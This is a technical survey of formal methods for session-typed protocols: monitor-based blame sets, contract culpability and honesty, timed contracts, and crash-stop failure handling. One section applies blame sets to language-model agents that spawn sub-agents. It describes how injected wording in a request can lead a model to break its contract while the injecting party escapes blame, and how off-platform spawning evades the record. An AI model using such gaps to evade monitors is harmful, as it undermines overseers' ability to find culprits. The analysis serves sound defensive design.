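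Another option is to give each process a local monitor that checks incoming messages but not those its own process sends. This suits organisations that distrust each other, but it detects a bad message only on arrival. The other participants would also need some way to verify an alarm raised on a machine they do not trust.

Jia and colleagues instead put the monitor at the ends of each queue, where it checks each message before it enters. The sender is the process that asks to send, so there is nothing to reconstruct. Messages don't need a second check when they leave the queue.

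Digital signatures can lead a monitor to blame the wrong process, because they identify who wrote a message but not who sent it this time. Suppose every process signs its messages and the monitor checks them on arrival. Process $c$ sends $b$ a signed integer, which is legal at that point. Later, $b$ puts the same signed integer back on the channel when the type calls for something else. The monitor finds an illegal message with a valid signature from $c$, although $c$ did nothing wrong. To fix this, the system would have to record which processes have access to which channels, or attach more detail about its origin to every message. Both are more complicated than checking at the entrance.

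The relay has an advantage for richer contracts because it can store values and calculate with them. Gommerstadt, Jia and Pfenning (2022) give the example of a relay that passes a number to a factoring service and checks that the two factors it receives multiply to the original number. A session type specifies only that the factors are integers.

### The blame rule and three attacks on a camera

The monitor keeps a *spawning graph*, with an arrow from each process to every process that it starts. Suppose process $a$ tries to send a message that its channel's type forbids. The monitor follows the arrows back from $a$ to the original ancestor $c_1$ and blames everyone on the path:

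$$
c_1 \to c_2 \to \cdots \to c_n \to a \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \text{blame set} = \{c_1, c_2, \ldots, c_n, a\}
$$

Agent $a$ certainly sent the message. The set also includes its ancestors because $a$ may have been faithfully running bad code that one of them gave it.

Jia and colleagues illustrate the rule with a photo-sharing application $s$, a camera and a user. The camera takes a picture only if the application gives it a fresh permission from the user. The permission is a channel, and the process that provides it must send the label "once" followed by a token signed with the user's private key. The monitor verifies the signature.

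In the first attack, $s$ is compromised and sends the camera an integer instead of a permission channel. The monitor stops the integer before it enters the camera's queue. No other process started $s$, so the blame set is $\{s\}$.

In another attack, the compromised application tries to forge a permission. It starts a new process $d$ and gives the camera a channel to it. The monitor allows this because the type requires a channel. Then $d$ sends "once", which is also legal, followed by a token signed with the wrong key. The monitor raises an alarm on $d$, and since $s$ started $d$, the blame set is $\{s,d\}$.

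Now suppose the application works correctly and has obtained a genuine permission from the user. It starts a process $d$ to pass the permission to the camera, but an attacker takes over $d$ and sends an integer where the type requires "once". The monitor again raises the alarm on $d$, and the blame set is again $\{s,d\}$, although this time the application is innocent. The attacker gets no picture, but the user's legitimate request also fails.

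| Attack | Compromised process | Sender of the illegal message | Blame set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer instead of a permission | $s$ | $s$ | $\{s\}$ |
| Permission signed with the wrong key | $s$ | $d$ | $\{s,d\}$ |
| Takeover of the process passing on a genuine permission | $d$ | $d$ | $\{s,d\}$ |

### Three theorems and a conjecture

Jia and colleagues prove that the blame is correct, meaning that if every process is well-typed at the start and the monitor later raises an alarm, at least one process in the blame set has made a havoc move. The theorem does not rule out compromised processes outside the set.

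The proof relies on the monitor checking every message before it enters a queue. A process that nobody has tampered with therefore receives only messages that its type allows, so it keeps following its type and never sends an illegal message. Jia and colleagues show that each step of the computation either preserves this property or raises an alarm on a process that is compromised or descends from a compromised one. They extend the result to runs of any length by induction.

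It follows that the monitor never raises an alarm if all processes are well-typed and no attacker intervenes. They also prove *transparency*, meaning that under the same conditions, every run with the monitor is also a possible run without it. A monitor that held back every message would also meet this condition. *Session-Typed Concurrent Contracts* (Gommerstadt, 2019) proves the converse for a revised version of the system, so the monitor does not prevent anything that compliant processes could do without it.

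A monitor that always blamed every process would be correct, so correctness is of little use without some limit on the size of the blame set. Jia and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that their blame sets are *minimal*, meaning as small as the monitor's observations allow. They support the conjecture with an example in which $b$ starts $b_1$, which starts $b_2$, which sends an illegal message. The attacker could have taken over $b$ before it started $b_1$, or $b_1$ before it started $b_2$, or $b_2$ just before it sent the message. The monitor observes the same events in all three cases, so it cannot exclude any of the three processes.

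These results apply only to violations that can be detected on a single channel. They do not cover S's early receipt or B's contradictory messages to S and P, because each of those messages is legal on its own channel. The monitors of Bocchi and colleagues can block both violations, but they have no accompanying theorem about who is to blame.

### An alarm ends the whole computation

Jia and colleagues assume that the entire distributed computation aborts after an alarm, and they leave recovery to another level of the system. The illegal message never reaches its recipient, so safety holds, but progress is lost for every process, including those not involved in the violation. An attacker who controls a single process can shut down the whole system by sending one illegal message, as the third camera attack shows on a small scale.

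Progress can also fail without an alarm. In one of the paper's examples, a compromised process $c$ is a client of process $a$. It starts a new process $d$, lets $d$ listen on the channel to $a$, and sends $a$ a channel to $d$. Then $a$ and $d$ each wait for a message from the other. No message had the wrong type, so the monitor raises no alarm and blames no process. Deciding which process is at fault for a message that never came requires a different theory.

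### Blame sets when agents start sub-agents

A language-model agent can often start sub-agents, write their instructions and give each a part of its task. Under the 2016 rule, the blame set grows with the length of the chain of agents that started one another, ending with the sender, and not with the total number of agents. If a coordinating agent starts a hundred sub-agents directly and one of them sends an illegal message, the blame set contains only the coordinator and that sub-agent. If each agent in a chain of ten starts the next, and the last one sends the message, all ten are in the set.

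A blame set of ten agents is little help to an operator. Suspending all ten removes at least one culprit but may also remove nine innocent agents. Suspending only the last agent may leave the source of the bad instructions running, and it could then start another sub-agent with the same instructions. The coordinator is in every blame set, however well it behaves. If many of its sub-agents fail in separate runs, the operator has reason to suspect it, but the theorem covers only one run at a time, so it can't be used to prove from this pattern that the coordinator is at fault.

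Gommerstadt shows how to reduce the set to one process. If the monitor can type-check the code of a new process before it starts, a successful check clears the parent, and the monitor blames only the process that causes any later alarm. If the check fails, the monitor blames the parent immediately. In the forged-permission attack, the application cannot write code that produces the user's signature, so the check fails and the monitor blames the application alone, before $d$ exists.

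The ordinary program around a model can pass such a check if somebody has access to its code, but the model and its instructions cannot. Jia and colleagues mention another option, designating some processes as trusted to make blame more precise. An operator who trusts the coordinator could leave it out of the set, but if that trust is misplaced, the set may no longer contain the culprit.

The correctness theorem also guarantees less about models than about programs. It assumes that every process starts out well-typed and concludes that somebody has since replaced the code of at least one process in the blame set. A model was never well-typed, so under the theorem it counts as replaced from the start, and any blame set that contains a model is trivially correct. The theorem still protects the ordinary programs, since a blame set can never consist only of type-checked programs that nobody has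 tampered with.

Assigning blame this way depends on a complete spawning graph. In Jia and colleagues' system, a process can start another only through the trusted network layer, which records each start. An agent that starts helpers on another company's platform may leave no such record, and the blame set would then omit that agent.

Even a complete graph records only which agent created which, but a model can go wrong because of text from an agent that did not create it. Suppose B's request contains wording that leads S, a language model, to send a receipt instead of a quote. The blame set consists of S and its ancestors. It excludes B because a request is allowed to contain any text. This is contractually correct, since S had to send a quote whatever the request said. But an operator who looked only at the blame set would replace S and leave B free to send the same request to S's replacement.

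## Deciding who is at fault when an agent does not act

If B accepts the quote and never pays, no monitor raises an alarm, because B has sent nothing that its local type forbids. There is also no blame set, because the rule for building one starts from the sender of an illegal message. To assign responsibility for a message that never came, an observer needs to know whose turn it was. *On the realizability of contracts in dishonest systems* (Bartoletti, Tuosto and Zunino, 2012) presents a theory for this purpose, in which participants agree on contracts and may then break them. Most earlier work assumed that services keep their contracts.

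### Contracts between two parties

A *unilateral contract* describes what one participant promises to do. It has two main forms:

$$
\bigoplus_{i\in I} a_i\,;\,c_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i\in I} a_i\,.\,c_i
$$

In an *internal choice*, the participant picks one of the actions $a_i$ and continues with $c_i$. In an *external choice*, it waits for the other party to pick and then follows. Each action $a$ has a counterpart $\bar a$; for example, receiving a message is the counterpart of sending one. A *bilateral contract*, written $\text{A says } c \mid \text{B says } d$, combines the contracts of two participants and changes as they act, so it always shows what each still has to do.

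The theory covers two parties, so suppose that B pays S directly, without the payment agent. Once B has the quote, the bilateral contract is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{B says}\quad & \text{accept}\,;\,\text{pay}\,;\,\overline{\text{receipt}}\,.\,E \;\;\oplus\;\; \text{reject}\,;\,E\\
\text{S says}\quad & \overline{\text{accept}}\,.\,\overline{\text{pay}}\,.\,\text{receipt}\,;\,E \;\;+\;\; \overline{\text{reject}}\,.\,E
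\end{aligned}
$$

where $E$ is a contract with nothing left to do except end.

Two contracts are *compliant* if they fit together, whether or not anyone later keeps them. To check this, list the *ready sets* of each contract. An internal choice has one ready set per branch, because the participant may insist on any of them. An external choice has a single ready set with all its branches, because it offers them all at once. Write $\text{co}(X)$ for the counterparts of the actions in $X$. The contracts $c$ and $d$ are compliant if

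$$
\text{co}(X)\cap Y \neq \emptyset \quad\text{for all } X\in RS(c),\; Y\in RS(d)
$$

and if this remains true after every step. (The condition does not apply while one side still has to take in a message that the other has chosen.) In the purchase, B has the ready sets {accept} and {reject}, and S has one set with the counterparts of both, so the contracts pass. If S had no branch for a rejection, they would fail. A buyer's contract that ends on delivery also fails against a seller's contract that expects payment after delivery, because one party could leave while the other was still owed something.

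### Culpability

Let $\gamma$ be the current bilateral contract, $c$ the part of it that A still has to carry out, $e$ the action of ending successfully, and 0 the contract of a participant that has failed. Then

$$
\text{A is culpable in } \gamma \iff c = 0 \;\;\lor\;\; \Bigl(\gamma \overset{\text{A says } e}{\nrightarrow} \;\land\; \exists a.\; \gamma \overset{\text{A says } a}{\longrightarrow}\Bigr)
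$$

An agent A is culpable if its contract lets it act now and does not yet let it end. This is the more important of two cases. The other arises when the other party has legitimately picked an action that A's contract does not support, which can't happen if the contracts are compliant.

The purchase then runs as follows:

| Latest event | What has to happen next | Culpable |
|---|---|---|
| B takes in the quote | B accepts or rejects | B |
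| B accepts | S takes in the acceptance | S |
| S takes in the acceptance | B pays | B |
| B pays | S takes in the payment | S |
| S takes in the payment | S sends the receipt | S |
| S sends the receipt | B takes it in | B |
| B takes in the receipt | Nothing | Nobody |

A buyer that accepts and never pays stops the purchase in the third row. B and S are both idle, but only B is culpable, because S has nothing to do under its contract until the payment arrives.

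Bartoletti and colleagues prove that if two contracts are compliant, then in every state they can reach, either both have succeeded or at least one participant is culpable. If neither is culpable, then neither has a message to take in or a choice it must make before it can end. So either both can end, or each is waiting for the other to pick an action and they have no action in common. Compliance rules out the second case, so both can end, which means both have succeeded.

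They also prove that a culpable participant whose contract has not failed can clear itself in at most two actions, with no help from the other party. It first takes in any waiting message. If it then has to send something, it does so, and the next duty falls on the other party. S does both when it takes in the payment and sends the receipt. This result depends on the contract language not letting a participant choose between sending one message and waiting for another. If it did, a participant that legitimately decided not to send could clear itself only if the other party sent something.

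The first theorem requires somebody, usually a broker, to check that the contracts are compliant before the session opens. *Combining behavioural types with security analysis* (Bartoletti, Castellani and colleagues, 2015) describes how a dishonest broker could exploit this role. One participant's contract is to pay and then receive goods, or to abort. The broker pairs it with an accomplice whose contract is to take a payment and end. Once the victim has paid, the accomplice has fulfilled its contract, so nobody can blame it. The victim can protect itself by always choosing to abort, but then it never buys anything.

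### A seller caught between two sessions

A contract describes what a participant promises, but the participant's code may do something else. Bartoletti and colleagues model both in CO₂, a small formal language for contract-oriented computing. A participant uses `tell` to advertise a contract, `fuse` to open a session between two compliant contracts, `do` to perform an action in a session, and `ask` to inspect the contract of a session. A `do` step succeeds only if the contract allows the action. If S tries to send a receipt while it owes a quote, nothing happens, and S remains culpable for the quote.

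In this theory, a participant is *honest* if its code ensures that nothing the others do can leave it permanently culpable, whatever its intentions. The formal definition considers every state that any system containing the participant can reach. From each state, the participant runs alone and is assumed to eventually take any step that stays open to it. It is honest if, from every such state and in every session, it always reaches a point where it is not culpable.

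A well-meaning seller can easily fail this test. The 2015 survey describes a seller S that takes payment from a client B, orders the item from a wholesaler W, waits for it to arrive and then ships it. If W never delivers, W is culpable in its session with S. But S has taken B's money and promised to ship, so S is culpable in its session with B. S's code can only wait for W, so S stays culpable and is therefore dishonest. If B has promised the item to somebody else, B can become culpable too.

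To repair this, S needs both a different contract and different code. If its contract with B allows only shipping, no code can help a seller with no stock of its own. The contract should let S choose between shipping and a refund after it has taken the payment. S's code can follow a pattern from *Choreography Synthesis as Contract Agreement* (Lange and Scalas, 2013), which is to wait for the first session but continue with both sessions independently after a timeout.

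```
Dishonest seller                 Honest seller

receive payment from B           receive payment from B
send order to W                  send order to W
receive item from W              either
send item to B                       receive item from W
                                     send item to B
                                 or, after a timeout, both of
                                     - send refund to B
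                                     - receive item from W,

whenever it comes
```

In the last step of the honest version, S still accepts W's delivery after refunding B, because the refund does not cancel S's promise to W. If S stopped listening to W after the refund, it would become culpable towards W as soon as a late item arrived. The code assumes that S already has an open session with a wholesaler. If S might not find one, the code needs a refund branch for that case too.

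S cannot avoid this work by relying on a monitor. Bartoletti, Tuosto and Zunino point out that a monitor with a local view cannot tell whether an expected message is missing because the partner is breaking its contract or because someone else is delaying the partner. The definition of culpability does not distinguish between these cases, so S owes B the item or a refund whatever W does.

### Why honesty is undecidable, and a test that still works

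Bartoletti and colleagues prove that no program can read an agent's CO₂ code and correctly decide, in every case, whether the agent is honest. For any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, they construct a participant that promises to repeat some action forever. The participant simulates the machine while repeating the action, and stops performing the action if the machine halts. It is therefore dishonest exactly when the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a Turing machine halts.

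The construction handles a tape of unlimited length by having the participant keep each cell in a separate session with a partner from its surroundings. If a partner stops cooperating, the simulation may freeze, but that partner is then culpable in that session and the participant keeps performing the promised action. The participant becomes dishonest only if the others cooperate and the machine halts.

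A program can detect dishonesty by searching all possible surroundings, and all finite runs in them, for a case where the participant is stuck in a culpable state. The search eventually finds such a case if the participant is dishonest, but never ends if it is honest.

Bartoletti and colleagues give a test that is sufficient but not necessary for honesty. It replaces the other participants with an abstract environment that can do at least everything real ones can. After each contract the participant advertises, its code must eventually offer what the contract requires, and the same must hold after each further step. The code must offer at least one branch when the participant chooses and every branch when the other party chooses. Code that passes is honest in all surroundings, because the abstract environment covers every situation that real participants can produce. If the code never starts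 parallel processes inside a loop, it has finitely many states, and a model checker can run the test automatically.

The test rejects some honest participants. In one example, a store's contract lets the buyer pay by card or bank transfer, but the store's code can handle only cards. Before committing to a sale, the store uses `ask` to check that the buyer has promised not to pay by transfer, and aborts otherwise. The store is honest, but it fails because the test doesn't account for the buyer's promises.

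*Honesty by Typing* (Bartoletti, Scalas and colleagues, 2012) replaces the test with a type system, which can also approve some programs with infinitely many states. It works for both synchronous and queued messages. Compliance is undecidable with unlimited queues, since two contracts that communicate through them can simulate a Turing machine. But contracts that are compliant without queues remain compliant with them, so a broker can run the simpler check without queues, although it will reject a few pairs that would have worked with them.

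All of these checks need the participant's code. According to the 2015 survey, such analysis is pointless for an untrusted participant, which controls its own code and can change it at run time, so developers check honesty in their own agents. If an agent uses a language model, they can check only the program around the model, which needs a timeout in case the model doesn't answer. Culpability is easier to apply because it depends only on the contracts and what has happened so far.

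### Steering a careless participant into a breach

If the system imposes penalties for breaches, an attacker can try to make someone else commit one. *Honesty by Typing* gives the example of an online store that sells apples and bananas. Bananas cost €1 when they are in stock. When they aren't, the store orders them from a distributor for €2 and quotes the buyer €3. The buyer may then pay or cancel. The store's contract with the distributor likewise requires it to pay or quit once it has ordered.

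In the normal case, the store's code correctly places the order, sends the quote, waits for the buyer's payment and then pays the distributor. But it has no step for a buyer who cancels. An attacker can therefore order bananas when they are out of stock and cancel as soon as the quote arrives. The distributor then waits for the store to pay or quit. The store does neither, so it is culpable. Because the contract allows the buyer to cancel, the attacker incurs no penalty and can repeat this until the store's reputation is too low for any buyer to open a session with it.

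The same code can fail in three other ways:

- The buyer neither pays nor cancels, and the store again leaves the distributor waiting.
- The store finds no distributor, and the buyer gets neither a quote nor an abort message.
- The distributor takes the money and does not deliver, and the buyer gets neither bananas nor a refund.

In each case, the store's duty in one session depends on an event in another. The store can prevent the attack by telling the distributor that it quits whenever a buyer cancels. The other failures need timeouts, like the one in the honest seller above.

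### Culpability among several participants

Lange and Scalas extend the theory to any number of parties. Each participant advertises a local type as its contract, and a set of contracts is compliant if an algorithm can build a global protocol whose projections are those contracts. A participant is culpable in a session if the contracts allow it to take the next step, by sending a message or reading one from a queue.

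This definition identifies who is at fault in a case where S alone could not. In the purchase with the payment agent P, if B has accepted, S has read the acceptance, and nothing further happens, then the only step the contracts allow is B's payment, so only B is culpable. If B had paid and P had read the payment, only P would be culpable. S receives nothing further in either case, so an observer can tell them apart only by knowing the state of the whole session, which CO₂ assumes is on record.

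Lange and Scalas prove that an unfinished session always has at least one culpable participant. There can be more than one. For example, until S reads the acceptance, both S and B are culpable, because S has to read it and B has to pay. Lange and Scalas also prove that an honest participant can always take the step required of it, though it may first have to take some internal steps or advertise further contracts.

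Their progress theorem is stronger than the one for ordinary session types. If all participants are honest, a system with an unfinished session can always take another step, even when they take part in several sessions at once. The two interleaved purchases that Hou and colleagues' theorem does not cover are not a counterexample, because B and S are both dishonest. Each lets a duty in one session wait for an event in another. The stronger result needs a stronger assumption, since type-checking each session separately does not establish honesty.

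The honesty assumption is also stricter than progress requires. Suppose A may send B either an integer or a true-or-false value, and B can handle only the integer. B counts as dishonest even if A's code always sends integers, because honesty has to hold in every context. Lange and Scalas suggest "group honesty" for agents that one organisation develops together, but leave it to future work.

### Deadlines

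"Culpable" has a milder meaning in this theory than in everyday use. B becomes culpable the moment S receives B's acceptance, even if B pays a millisecond later, and compliant participants become culpable at almost every turn. B breaks its contract only if it *never* pays, and no finite record can show that, because B could still pay next and the run would then be entirely legal. Without a deadline, an external judge can therefore establish only who has to act next, although Bartoletti, Tuosto and Zunino write that such a judge can always detect who is violating the contract.

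Bartoletti, Cimoli and Murgia (2017), in *Timed Session Types*, add clocks to two-party contracts. Each action can have a time window and can reset a clock. If B must pay within 24 hours of accepting, its contract after the quote includes the branch

$$
!\text{accept}\{t\}\,.\;!\text{pay}\{t<24\}\,.\;?\text{receipt}
$$

The first pair of braces resets the clock $t$ when B accepts, and the second requires the payment before $t$ reaches 24.

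Deadlines make compliance harder to achieve. In one example, a weather service receives a postcode and may take up to 10 time units to reply, but its client waits for only 7. The two contracts would be compliant only without these time limits. Some timed contracts have no compliant partner. For example, one client may send its postcode at any time before 10 but must receive the weather before 7 on the same clock, so if it sends at time 8, no reply can be in time. Bartoletti, Cimoli and Murgia prove that an algorithm can detect both problems. They check a pair of contracts by translating both into timed automata, which are finite automata with clocks, and using an existing model checker to look for deadlocks.

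Their monitor separates two states that the 2012 theory had combined. A participant is *on duty* if it has to make the next move and can still do so in time. It is culpable, in the 2017 sense, only after it has broken the contract. It can do this in three ways:

- It performs an action that the contract forbids, which includes a permitted action at the wrong time.
- It lets time run out on every branch of a choice that it had to make.
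- It does not take in a message as soon as the other party has sent it.

If B has accepted but not paid after ten hours, it is on duty. After 24 hours it is culpable, even if it pays later. With this deadline, a finite record with times is enough for a verdict, and the monitor always reaches the same verdict from the same record. For compliant contracts, at most one participant is on duty at any moment. If neither is on duty, either both have succeeded or somebody has broken the contract.

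The paper's main example is a simplified version of PayPal's buyer protection. A buyer can open a dispute within 180 days of paying, and can turn it into a claim within 20 days of opening it, though not in the first 7 days after the payment. The last steps of the service's contract are

$$
?\text{claim}\{t_d<20 \land t_{pay}>7,\; t_c\}\,.\;?\text{rcpt}\{t_c<3,\; t_c\}\,.\;!\text{refund}\{t_c<7\}
$$

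where $t_{pay}$ counts the days since the payment, $t_d$ since the dispute, and $t_c$ since the most recent step of the claim. The buyer has 3 days to send proof of payment, and the service then has 7 days to pay the refund. If the refund has not gone out by then, the record shows that the service is at fault.

Deadlines also limit how long a participant can wait for another and still be honest. If S must ship or refund within 24 hours of B's payment, it can't wait two days for W before it decides.

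The verdict also depends on how well the monitor can measure time. In the 2017 model, both parties communicate through a server that sees every message and keeps the time, and messages arrive without delay. An agent that accepts a message even slightly late is in breach, so an agent built on a slow AI model would need a surrounding program that accepts messages immediately, even if the AI model reads them later. On a real network, B could pay after 23 hours and the payment could reach the server after 25, so the monitor would find B culpable although B had paid on time. The missed deadline also would not show whether B had crashed, refused to pay or was slow, which is a problem for failure detectors.

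## Keeping a protocol going after a participant stops

If P crashes after taking B's payment, finding P culpable does not help B and S finish. The protocol needs a branch that specifies what they do next.

Barwell and colleagues add such branches to session types for synchronous messages. *Designing Asynchronous Multiparty Protocols with Crash-Stop Failures* (Barwell, Hou, Yoshida and Zhou, 2023) does the same for messages that wait in queues.

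### Reliable participants and crash branches

Barwell and colleagues make three assumptions about failures:

- A crashed participant never recovers.
- Channels deliver messages in order and lose none, except those sent to a participant that has crashed.
- Every participant has a *failure detector*, a component that reports whether a peer has stopped. The detector is accurate, so a participant that waits for a crashed peer finds out, and nobody takes a live peer for a crashed one.

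The designer also chooses a set $\mathcal{R}$ of participants assumed never to crash. Any participant outside $\mathcal{R}$ may crash at any moment before finishing. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains every participant, the result is the ordinary theory, and if $\mathcal{R}$ is empty, any participant may crash.

A crash branch carries the special label `crash`, which no program can send. A participant waiting for a message takes the crash branch when its detector reports that the sender has stopped. Only receivers detect crashes. A participant that sends a message to a crashed peer carries on, and the message disappears.

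When messages are queued, P can send one and crash before S reads it. Hou and colleagues let S read that message as usual. S may take the crash branch only if P has stopped and S's queue holds nothing more from P.

### The purchase with an unreliable payment agent

Suppose P may crash but B and S are reliable, so $\mathcal{R} = \{B, S\}$. The only message anyone awaits from P is paid, so the protocol needs one crash branch, at S:

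```
B -> S : request(text)
S -> B : quote(amount)
B -> S : { accept.  B -> P : pay(amount)
                    P -> S : { paid(amount).  S -> B : receipt(text)

end,
                               crash.         S -> B : failed

end },

           reject.  B -> P : cancel
                    end }
```

Hou and colleagues change two cases of projection. Leaving out content types again, the rule is

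$$
(q \to r : \{m_i.G_i\}_{i \in I}) \upharpoonright_{\mathcal{R}} p =
\begin{cases}
r\,!\,\{m_i.(G_i \upharpoonright_{\mathcal{R}} p)\}_{i\in I,\; m_i \neq \text{crash}} & \text{if } p = q\\
q\,?\,\{m_i.(G_i \upharpoonright_{\mathcal{R}} p)\}_{i\in I} & \text{if } p = r \text{, and } q \in \mathcal{R} \text{ or some } m_k = \text{crash}\\
\bigsqcap_{i\in I} (G_i \upharpoonright_{\mathcal{R}} p) & \text{otherwise}
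\end{cases}
$$

The sender's type omits the crash branch, since a crashed participant has nothing left to do. The receiver's type must include one unless the sender is reliable. For the purchase this gives:

```
B :  S!request(text). S?quote(amount).
     S!{ accept. P!pay(amount). S?{ receipt(text). end,
                                    failed. end },
         reject. P!cancel. end }

S :  B?request(text). B!quote(amount).
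     B?{ accept. P?{ paid(amount). B!receipt(text). end,
                     crash. B!failed. end },
         reject. end }

P :  B?{ pay(amount). S!paid(amount). end,
         cancel. end }
```

P's type is the same as before. B never waits for a message from P, so it cannot detect the crash itself. It learns the outcome from S, which sends either receipt or failed. What happens depends on when P stops:

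| P stops | What B and S do | Outcome for B |
|---|---|---|
| Before it takes in pay | B's payment message disappears, and S takes the crash branch | failed, and P has taken no money |
| After it takes in pay, before it sends paid | S takes the crash branch | failed, but the money may have moved |
| After it sends paid, before S reads it | S reads paid and never needs the crash branch | receipt |
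| After B has rejected the quote | B's cancel may disappear, and nobody notices the crash | Nothing further |

B receives the same message in the first two rows. The crash branch ends the conversation without establishing whether B has paid. To find out, B would have to ask the bank or a restarted P, and neither theory yet covers participants that recover.

The third row depends on how the network treats messages from a crashed sender. Hou and colleagues point out that a TCP connection may close when a peer crashes, discarding any unread messages. S would then send "failed" even though P had already confirmed the payment. They say their main theorems would still hold if messages were lost this way.

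### Missing branches and wrong assumptions

If the designer leaves out the crash branch, projection onto S fails because P is outside $\mathcal{R}$. If the developers run the old local types anyway and P stops before sending paid, S waits for P with no branch to handle the crash, and B waits for S.

Hou and colleagues count this as a failure of safety as well as progress, because they add a condition to the usual definition of safety. Let $T_p$ be what remains of $p$'s local type, with $T_p = \text{stop}$ if $p$ has crashed. In every reachable state,

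$$
T_p = \text{stop} \;\land\; T_q = p\,?\,\{m_i.T_i\}_{i\in I} \;\land\; \text{queue}(p,q) \text{ is empty} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{crash} \in \{m_i\}_{i\in I}
$$

A designer might instead include the crash branch but have S end there without telling B. S could then finish, but B would still be waiting for a receipt. Projection also rejects this version, for the same reason it rejects the purchase without a cancel message.

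Projection cannot check the choice of $\mathcal{R}$. Suppose B, which the protocol treats as reliable, crashes after accepting the quote but before paying. P has no crash branch for B, so it waits for B's payment forever. S also waits forever, because its crash branch runs only if P crashes, and P is still running.

### What the theorems guarantee

Hou and colleagues prove that the local types projected from a global protocol have three properties, provided that no participant in $\mathcal{R}$ crashes:

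- *Safety*: a receiver can handle any message that reaches the front of its queue from the sender it is waiting for, and it has a crash branch whenever it needs one.
- *Deadlock-freedom*: if no further step is possible, every participant has either finished or crashed, and no unread message remains in the queue of a participant that finished.
- *Liveness*: after any number of crashes, if there are no more and the run is fair, then every message in a live participant's queue is eventually read, and every waiting participant eventually receives a message or detects a crash.

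Fairness here includes the assumption that participants eventually act on every crash they can detect. Hou and colleagues also prove that programs that type-check against these local types never deadlock, are live, and follow the global protocol.

Barwell and colleagues prove similar results without a global protocol. A designer writes the local types directly, and the model checker mCRL2 explores every state they can reach together, including every possible crash. The designer can then check whether the types are safe, deadlock-free or live, and whether they always terminate. The results of these checks also apply to the programs, under the same single-session conditions as in the theory without crashes.

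Allowing for crashes can greatly increase the number of states. In one example, a client asks a server for an internet address. The system has 10 states and 15 transitions if all participants are reliable, but 101 states and 427 transitions if the server may crash and a backup can take over. In another example, two buyers split the cost of a book from a seller, and any of the three may crash at any time. If the second buyer crashes after they agree on the split, the first can complete the purchase alone. This system has 1,409 states and 10,248 transitions, but the model checker verified all the properties within 100 milliseconds on a desktop processor.

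Projection avoids this search but accepts fewer protocols. It cannot handle the address example because the backup server waits only for the main server to crash, and a global protocol in Hou and colleagues' theory cannot contain a message whose only branch is `crash`. They accept this limit because the more general approach has problems with queues. They cite a theory by Le Brun and Dardha that covers queued, lost, reordered and delayed messages, but in that theory no algorithm can decide in every case whether the properties hold.

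Crash branches also make protocols longer. Hou and colleagues added them to seven protocols from the literature and used their tool, Teatrino, to generate Scala code from each. The largest version of OAuth, a login protocol with three participants, had 28 crash branches and 30 communications, up from 12 communications in the original. A travel-agency protocol grew only from 8 communications to 9. Teatrino generated the code within milliseconds, but Hou and colleagues did not measure how fast the code runs.

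Adding a backup can break liveness. Barwell and colleagues give an example in which $p$ keeps sending messages to $q$, and $q$ starts reading from a backup $r$ only if $p$ crashes. But $r$ tries to send from the beginning, so if $p$ never crashes, $r$ waits forever for $q$ to take its first message. The system is safe and deadlock-free but not live, and declaring more participants reliable doesn't help. A backup payment agent should therefore send nothing until P has crashed.

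### Cancelling the session instead

Other theories let a participant cancel a session. In *affine* session types, a participant may stop using a channel before the protocol is finished, and the failure spreads to the sessions it affects. Hou and colleagues cite a Rust implementation by Lagaillardie, Neykova and Yoshida, in which the type system requires programmers to handle such failures.

Cancellation would free B and S from waiting for P and save the designer from writing a branch for each crash. But it would end the conversation, whereas a crash branch can continue it, for instance with a backup payment agent. Crash branches can contain further crash branches, so the protocol can specify what happens if the backup crashes too. Barwell and colleagues note that the exception handlers in earlier theories cannot be nested this way.

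Some theories assume that one participant, the coordinator, is reliable. It detects a failure and announces it to everyone, and all the survivors then switch to the same recovery procedure. In Barwell and colleagues' theory, each participant detects crashes for itself, so one may already be handling a crash that another has not yet detected.

### Default values in place of crash branches

Peters, Nestmann and Wagner (2022), in *FTMPST*, study algorithms that tolerate failures without sending extra messages in response. Their types specify how much can go wrong in each interaction:

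| Interaction | Sender or receiver may crash | Network may lose the message | If the message does not come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly reliable | No | No | Cannot happen |
| Weakly reliable | Yes | No | The receiver takes a default branch |
| Unreliable | Yes | Yes | The receiver uses a default value |

In the purchase, the message "paid" could be unreliable, with a default amount of 0 in S's program. If S received nothing from P, it would continue with 0 and tell B that the payment had failed. Every unreliable message carries a label, so S cannot mistake one message for another. Without labels, a participant expecting a number and then a true-or-false value might read the true-or-false value as the number if the number got lost.

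Peters and colleagues do not let participants announce a choice with an unreliable message. Suppose B accepts the quote, the network loses the message, and S's default is to treat the quote as rejected. B and S then follow different legal branches of the protocol. A weakly reliable message prevents this because S takes the default only if B has crashed, so nobody is left in the other branch. If several participants need to know the choice, the sender must broadcast it to all of them in one step, because a sender that told them one at a time could crash partway through. In one of their examples, a dealer in a bar announces before each round of a dice game whether play continues. If a fight knocks the dealer out, both players take the default branch and the game ends.

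The theory leaves its user to specify exactly when crashes, losses and skipped messages can happen in a particular system. These conditions, called *failure patterns*, might limit the number of crashes or describe how accurate the failure detector is. The two kinds of default need different detectors because wrongly suspecting a crash has different consequences. A participant that skips an unreliable message loses only its value, but a wrong suspicion at a weakly reliable choice puts two live participants in different branches.

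Peters and colleagues prove the standard properties of session types for their system and use it to analyse a variant of Chandra and Toueg's algorithm for reaching agreement despite crashes. Their approach suits algorithms that can continue with an old or neutral value. A crash branch can contain steps that apply only after a crash, so it is more useful in a purchase, where somebody may have to arrange a refund.

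### Slow or dead?

An accurate failure detector is a strong assumption. Teatrino's generated code detects crashes with timeouts, which the programmer sets for each receive, but a timeout shows only that no message has arrived yet, not that the sender has crashed.

Suppose S waits 30 seconds for P, and P takes 40. S takes the crash branch, sends B failed and ends its session. P's paid message then arrives in S's queue, where nobody will read it. B has paid and may now pay again through another agent. Deadlock-freedom rules out such an unread message, but the theorem does not apply to this run because S took the crash branch when P had not crashed. S can't use that branch to tell P to stop either, because P's local type omits it, so P cannot handle a message sent from it.

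When there are several observers, a wrong suspicion can also lead some of them to regard a participant as crashed while others still regard it as working. Peters and colleagues describe this disagreement as one of the hardest problems in fault-tolerant algorithms. If B and S both waited for P with different timeouts, B could give up on the sale while S completed it.

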